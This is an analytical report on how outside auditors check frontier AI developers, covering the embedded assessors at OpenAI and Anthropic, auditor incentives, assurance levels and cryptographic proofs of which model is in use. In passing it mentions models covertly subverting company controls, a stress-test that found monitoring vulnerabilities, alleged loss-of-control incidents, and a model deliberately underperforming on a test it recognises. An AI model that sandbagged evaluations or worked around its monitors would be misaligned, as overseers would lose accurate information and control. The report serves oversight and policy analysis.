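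The former employees give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but gave no details and never put the reason in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said in posts on X that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property and invited OpenAI to put its concerns in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

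Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged breach, and it may have legal reasons not to. The three people it dismissed have an obvious interest in being believed, and it would be odd for a company to dismiss the people most useful to its auditors out of irritation alone.

The effect on auditing is much the same whoever is right. A researcher still at OpenAI knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, or something close to it, but doesn't know what they did wrong. The safest response is to say less to METR. It would help to publish a rule on what staff may tell an evaluator and to protect anyone who follows it.

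The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and a Redwood employee stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI chose METR as one of the assessors for its own embedded programme.

### OpenAI's four assessors

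OpenAI announced that programme on 16 November. The details in the table come mostly from the announcements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour) | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
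| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work is the most relevant to private deployment, because one of the claims it will check is that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

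The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that nobody has read a certain set of alerts since August, Apollo has to leave that out unless the logs prove it or OpenAI confirms it. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits the report, and repeated refusals would look bad. The rule also has a sensible purpose, since engineers can be wrong about what other teams do.

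These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Assessors don't get access to the staff Slack, and they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

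The subjects OpenAI chose may matter more than the missing Slack account, because an auditor who can report everything it sees can still miss problems in parts of the company it doesn't examine. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

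### Who pays, and who chooses?

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

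Faculty looks like a poor choice for an independent audit, whatever its technical skill. In a public letter in September, evaluators argued that embedded assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. More than 200 researchers have signed it. Accenture would fail that condition. A harsh report could put the joint business at risk, and that business may be worth much more than the evaluation fee.

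Goodfire's position is less clear. According to a news report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which is closer to consulting than to auditing.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it needs access from developers but not their money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

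Suppose a paid auditor expects $3 million in future fees from a client, and a candid report raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. The candid report then costs the auditor $1.2 million on average. If being exposed as dishonest would cost the auditor $5 million, an honest report is the cheaper choice only when the chance of exposure is above 24%. For an unpaid auditor, the $3 million would represent the value of future access. The chance of exposure is probably low in either case, because hardly anyone else can see the evidence.

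### An experiment with factory auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that measured the effects of changing auditors' incentives at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to submit pollution audits by private auditors, whom they normally chose and paid themselves.

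The researchers picked about half the plants at random, randomly assigned each an auditor, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), and their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Repeat measurements found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

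The results are strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who chooses and pays them. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

Some of the reform would be difficult to copy in AI. A second inspector can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, but no instrument measures the true level of misalignment, and two competent evaluators could honestly disagree. Random assignment needs many auditors who can do the same job. Perhaps only a handful could assess a frontier developer in depth, and assigning them at random might send a biology specialist to check a monitoring system. Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, while METR can only publish. AI developers also have more reason to claim that what auditors examine is a trade secret than factories have for their dust readings.

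Central payment would be easier. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could choose the evaluators and set their fees. The board could also repeat checks by giving a second team the same logs and comparing the two teams' conclusions.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best of existing practice in January 2026. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on company statements and considers risks across the whole company.

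They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company. The Hugging Face investigation shows that this is still far off, because the investigators depended on OpenAI to fill the gaps in its own records.

The 2026 arrangements can be placed on this scale roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Approximate level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
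| SecureBio at Anthropic | 1 | Reviews one chapter of a company report |
| OpenAI's four assessors | 1, with some features of 2 | Non-public access, but to separate subjects |
| Frontier Risk Report | Between 1 and 2 | Covers company-wide risk, but relies heavily on information the companies supplied |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | 2, if it works as described | Broad access and contact with staff |

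The scale measures how well the auditor can find out the truth, but it doesn't measure how well anyone else can check the auditor. METR had unusually deep access for its November study, yet readers saw little of the best evidence. A second score for how much of the evidence is public would show that difference.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop holding. This would suit internal deployment, where a company may change a model's permissions a week after the auditors leave. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the 50 or so contributors work at METR, Apollo and other organisations that could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to make the accrediting body independent of them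 as well, although the safeguards would make their work harder.

### The auditor clause in the White House accord

Independent evaluation is one of four safety measures in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its one-page text doesn't specify how the evaluations should work.

This leaves each company to decide what counts as compliance. OpenAI has said that its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That claim is plausible because the clause sets no minimum for access or publication. Another company might also claim to have complied after hiring an accounting firm to confirm that it has a safety policy.

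On 3 December, the companies set a deadline of the end of the month for hiring external auditors, which may encourage quick, shallow contracts. A company that had not yet started had 28 days, while OpenAI took 65 days to get from Altman's pledge to its first agreements, and those were narrow.

The clause is still useful as a public promise that others can hold the companies to. It would be much more useful if each company had to publish its auditor's name and fee, which subjects are off limits, and who decides on redactions, none of which would reveal anything about a model.

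### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. The comparison is sound on the value of working on site, weaker on staffing, and weakest on legal powers.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks get teams of resident examiners. The head of one American bank regulator told the Senate in 2012 that it had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. The bank had roughly 260,000 employees, or 4,000 per examiner, so METR's six people may each have fewer employees to cover. But they also have to understand the work of some 30,000 AI agents. They could use AI to read the logs, but if they used Claude, they would be relying on the system they are investigating.

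Having many examiners doesn't guarantee effective oversight. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office that government examiners had failed to stop.

An American bank can't choose its examiners or decide which records they see. The law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can order changes. METR has only the access that Anthropic agreed to. Only the courts have anything like a bank examiner's power over an AI developer, because they can order a company to hand over documents that an embedded evaluator could only request. California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its assessors, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

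METR has more freedom to publish its findings than bank examiners, whose reports are confidential. But examiners don't need publicity, because their agency can act on what they find. Publication is METR's only sanction, so a redaction weakens its oversight more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner's.

Banks also have settled accounting rules, minimum capital ratios and a common rating scale. AI evaluators have many draft standards, but no developer has to follow them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions its staff's contribution to AEF-1, a 2025 standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May, and in October METR proposed terms for embedded work, including private interviews with staff.

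Even examiners with legal authority and clear standards can find a problem without getting it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but didn't press hard enough. An agreement with an embedded evaluator could address this by stating what happens after a serious finding. For example, it could require staff to stop using the model for the affected work until the company has responded. The terms Anthropic and OpenAI have described contain no such rule.

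## Can a claim about a deployment be proved without showing the model?

A developer can prove a few narrow claims about a model without showing it to anyone. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released software that can prove which model wrote a short reply. But no such proof shows that a tested model is the one staff use, or that the company isn't running another model it has never mentioned. Proofs could replace some of the trust readers now place in auditors such as METR, but only after somebody has established which models exist.

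### An answer and nothing else

Andrew Trask and colleagues call the aim "structured transparency". An outsider learns the answer to an agreed question and nothing more.

Staff at Larch, the invented company from the disclosure example, use a model called Larch-5 internally. A regulator wants to know whether it scores below 80% on a secret 200-question biology test. Larch won't share the model's weights, and the tester won't share the questions because Larch could train on them. Suppose the true score is 148 out of 200, or 74%.

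*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides such problems into five parts, which apply to Larch as follows:

- input privacy: nobody sees the weights or the questions while the test runs;
- output privacy: nobody can work back from the result to the weights or the questions;
- input verification: the weights really are Larch-5's, and the questions are the agreed ones;
- output verification: somebody ran and marked the test correctly;
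- flow governance: everyone knows who may change the rules, repeat the test or move the limit.

Test results can themselves leak private information, an output privacy problem that is easy to overlook. If the tester reports exact scores, Larch could submit a fake model that always answers "A" and learn how many correct answers are "A". Reporting only "below 80%" and limiting the number of attempts reveals much less. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) points out that privacy also makes checking harder, since a recipient who can't see the inputs has more trouble knowing whether to believe the output.

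### Fixing which model is meant

Larch starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works rather like a sealed envelope. It combines the weights W with a long random number r and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint:

C = H(W, r)

Larch publishes C and keeps W and r secret. Nobody can work back from C to the weights, and Larch can't feasibly find a second model with the same fingerprint. To open the commitment later, Larch shows W and r to a regulator, who repeats the calculation.

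Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so Larch cannot quietly swap models. This sensitivity is awkward for internal systems that engineers keep retraining, because Tuesday's fingerprint would show that the model had changed since Monday's test but not whether the change mattered.

### Proving the score

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the biology test, it would work like this:

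1. Larch publishes its commitment to Larch-5.
2. The tester sends the questions, too late for Larch to train on them.
3. Larch runs the model and attaches a proof to each reply that the committed weights produced it from that question.
4. The tester checks the proofs and marks the replies.

In principle the proof could cover the marking too, so that Larch revealed only that fewer than 160 answers were right.

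It may seem odd that anyone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and a random test catches errors in that cheaply. Suppose Larch claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers x and tests whether:

A(Bx) = Cx

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but Larch writes 51 instead of 50. With x = (3, 10), the left side is (277, 629) and the right side is (277, 639), so the checker catches the error. The checker would miss it only if the second number in x were 0. If the checker draws that number from two billion possibilities, the chance of a miss is one in two billion.

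Real systems use more elaborate checks that also don't require the checker to see the matrices. The prover gets its random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so it can't pick convenient ones. Zero-knowledge systems add random masks so that the checks don't leak the weights.

Larch still has to see the questions to run its model on them. This method therefore keeps the model private, but the same questions can't be used again as an unseen test.

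### How far the proofs have got

Anthropic's FlashProve software can handle a very large model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a common AI chip. Committing to the model took 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

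At that speed, 200 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 31 minutes to prove and, at 17 seconds per question, just under an hour to check. That is practical for a test like Larch's. Proving everything a company's agents do would be much less practical, because FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text.

The limit of 1,024 tokens is more serious. A model that reasons at length before answering could use that up on one question, and a hacking test that runs for hours needs far more. FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture, though it hides the weights. Anthropic keeps architectural details even from METR's embedded staff, so it would have to fix this before using FlashProve on its own unreleased models. *NanoZK* (2026) makes the proof for each part of a model about the same size whatever the model's width, so proof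 size reveals less about the architecture, but its experiments used very small dimensions.

The system that produces a proof can also contain mistakes. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's main properties in the proof language Lean, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match.

### The proved model is not quite the one in use

Proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, but companies run their models with rounded decimals, whose sum can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. FlashProve therefore proves replies from a whole-number version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies Maverick had generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position.

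*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) measured how this affects test scores. It proves 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. The whole-number version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time and scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. The 1.4-point difference is small, but it could let a model whose original version scores 81% pass under an 80% limit, so a regulator should set the limit for proved scores a few points lower.

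Sable covers longer texts than FlashProve, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for open models.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the whole-number version altogether. The provider runs its model normally and later proves that a random sample of the steps was accurate to within rounding error. If a share σ of the work is bad, k samples catch it with probability:

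1 − (1 − σ)^k

If half the work is bad, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of avoiding detection.

By default, though, the scheme tolerates bad work as long as it is less than half of the total. That threshold suits the scheme's purpose of catching a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but not Larch's test, where the answer to a multiple-choice question may be one letter at the end of a long reply. Larch could change that letter and stay far below the threshold. Song expressly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

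Some faster checks reveal part of the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to a record of the whole calculation, then opens a random path through it, which exposes some of the model's weights. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4. An older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

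### Running the test in a sealed computer

A secure enclave can keep both the model and the questions secret. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves. In Larch's case:

1. The tester and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
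2. The enclave starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. Its hardware signs a statement of which program is running and which key belongs to it.
3. Larch and the tester check that signature. Larch then sends its encrypted weights, and the tester its encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the test, signs the fingerprints of the model and the test together with one overall result, and publishes them in a permanent log.

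An enclave can also load the same model for everyday use, start only if the fingerprint matches, and sign each reply. An internal deployment would need this step to show that the model staff use is the one that was tested.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit the enclave. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a GPU. Larch's 200 questions would take about 31 hours at that speed. The paper's introduction puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its detailed prices imply that this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, or 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The researchers expect enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

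Model size is the harder problem. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says current enclaves are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes. It also warns that these enclaves offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. Larch has that access if the enclave is in its own data centre.

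Using enclaves from several makers would make a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three enclaves, independently, the chance of faking all three signatures is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks the weights or questions rises to 14%.

| Tool | What Larch sees | What the tester sees | What the public sees | Whom outsiders must trust |
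|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment alone | Its own model | A fingerprint | The same fingerprint | Larch, for the score |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The questions, after it has committed | The replies and proofs, but not the weights | The result; the proofs too, if the tester publishes the questions | The tester's marking and the proof software |
| Enclave | The result | The result | The signed result | The enclave's maker and whoever guards the machine |

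With any of these tools, outsiders also have to trust Larch that the fingerprint belongs to the model its staff use.

The speeds below come from different hardware, so they give only a rough comparison.

| System | Model tested | Speed | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 44 tokens per second | No |
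| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Attestable Audits | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, compressed | 1.84 tokens per second | Yes |

Anyone can download all four models, so none of these results concerns a developer's secret model. Anthropic describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research prototype, and Ticong notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to build it into its commercial Claude services. At the May workshop, Koen van der Veen of the nonprofit OpenMined presented methods for audits that keep both the developer's and the auditor's material private. The technique is ready for a pilot on a small internal model, and a developer could show good faith by volunteering one.

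### Can chip records limit undeclared use?

An undeclared model still needs chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed three measures for enforcing rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory for an inspector to retrieve. Developers would keep enough records to prove how they had trained those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build a large secret stockpile.

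Similar accounts could put an upper limit on undeclared use:

undeclared use ≤ capacity of all chips − use that outsiders have verified

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests establishing the capacity by using unique identifiers to count chips and comparing a data centre's expected and actual power use. If 50,000 declared chips should draw 70 megawatts, including cooling, but the meter reads 77, the extra seven megawatts could power 5,000 undeclared chips. Entire hidden sites are harder to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends inspections, suppliers' documents and infrared satellite images, but warns that developers are getting better at spreading work over many small sites.

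Even good chip accounts are much better at ruling out the largest secret training runs than at ruling out secret use. If a developer has a million chips and the count is accurate to 1%, 10,000 chips could be missing from it. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, roughly an H100's peak, those chips could perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is most of the 10²⁶ at which the American state laws begin to apply. Using a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Anthropic's comparison ran Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s, so 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies of it.

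Larch could also declare every chip but lie about what the chips were doing, for example by recording its own agents' work as customer traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the data that passes through a data centre's network, having the developer commit to its records in advance, and rerunning a random sample in isolation. The paper proposes zero-knowledge proofs as a backup.

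Proving only a sample of requests limits the added computing bill. At FlashProve's highest overhead of 94 times, proving one request in 940 would add 10% to the bill. If 1% of a million requests had gone to a different model, a sample that size would miss all of them only about once in 40,000 attempts. The sample has to come from a complete log, but a developer could leave out the suspicious requests. An independent recording of the network traffic is meant to expose such omissions.

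Most of this remains a proposal. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a working prototype that reruns a model's calculations despite small differences between runs, and other researchers described early attempts to identify a chip's work from its power use. Proofs of training exist at a modest scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove a 512-token check on models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, excluding the work of committing to the weights. Such a check covers only a sample, which is far less than everything a frontier developer's chips do in a quarter.

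### What a valid proof can miss

Suppose Larch soundly proves that the model behind its fingerprint scored 74% on a biology test. That score may still misrepresent the risk from the model staff use. Staff may have since moved on to Larch-6, or Larch may have made the fingerprint from a deliberately weakened copy. The version staff use may also have search tools that would raise its score to 90%. Larch-5 may have recognised the test and done badly on purpose, in which case the proof would correctly confirm a misleading score. And if the real danger is hacking, a biology test doesn't measure it.

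Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). The main worry with this use is an undeclared model, because a company that broke a limit would be unlikely to publish a commitment to the model involved. In the earlier example of 100 deployments, developers never submitted seven of the ten unsafe ones, and no proof about the others would have found them.

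To narrow this gap, a regulator would first need an inventory in which Larch commits to each model before staff start using it. Larch would then assign all its computing time to models on that list, and outsiders would compare the total with chip counts and power readings. If the total fell short, inspectors would know where to look, but the shortfall wouldn't prove that Larch had a secret model, since chips also break down and sit idle.

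Human auditors would have to do the rest. They can choose tests that match how staff use the model, including the same tools and permissions, and ask engineers which model they used last week. An embedded evaluator could also pick a running server at random, calculate the fingerprint of its loaded weights, and look for that fingerprint in the inventory. This check needs no zero-knowledge proof and takes little computing power, but the developer has to let the evaluator choose the server without warning.

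Developers could start making commitments now, before the rest of the system exists. After an incident, a regulator could then ask a company to open the commitment for the model involved and confirm that the auditors had tested that same model. If the company had made no commitment for that model, the regulator would know that the inventory was incomplete.
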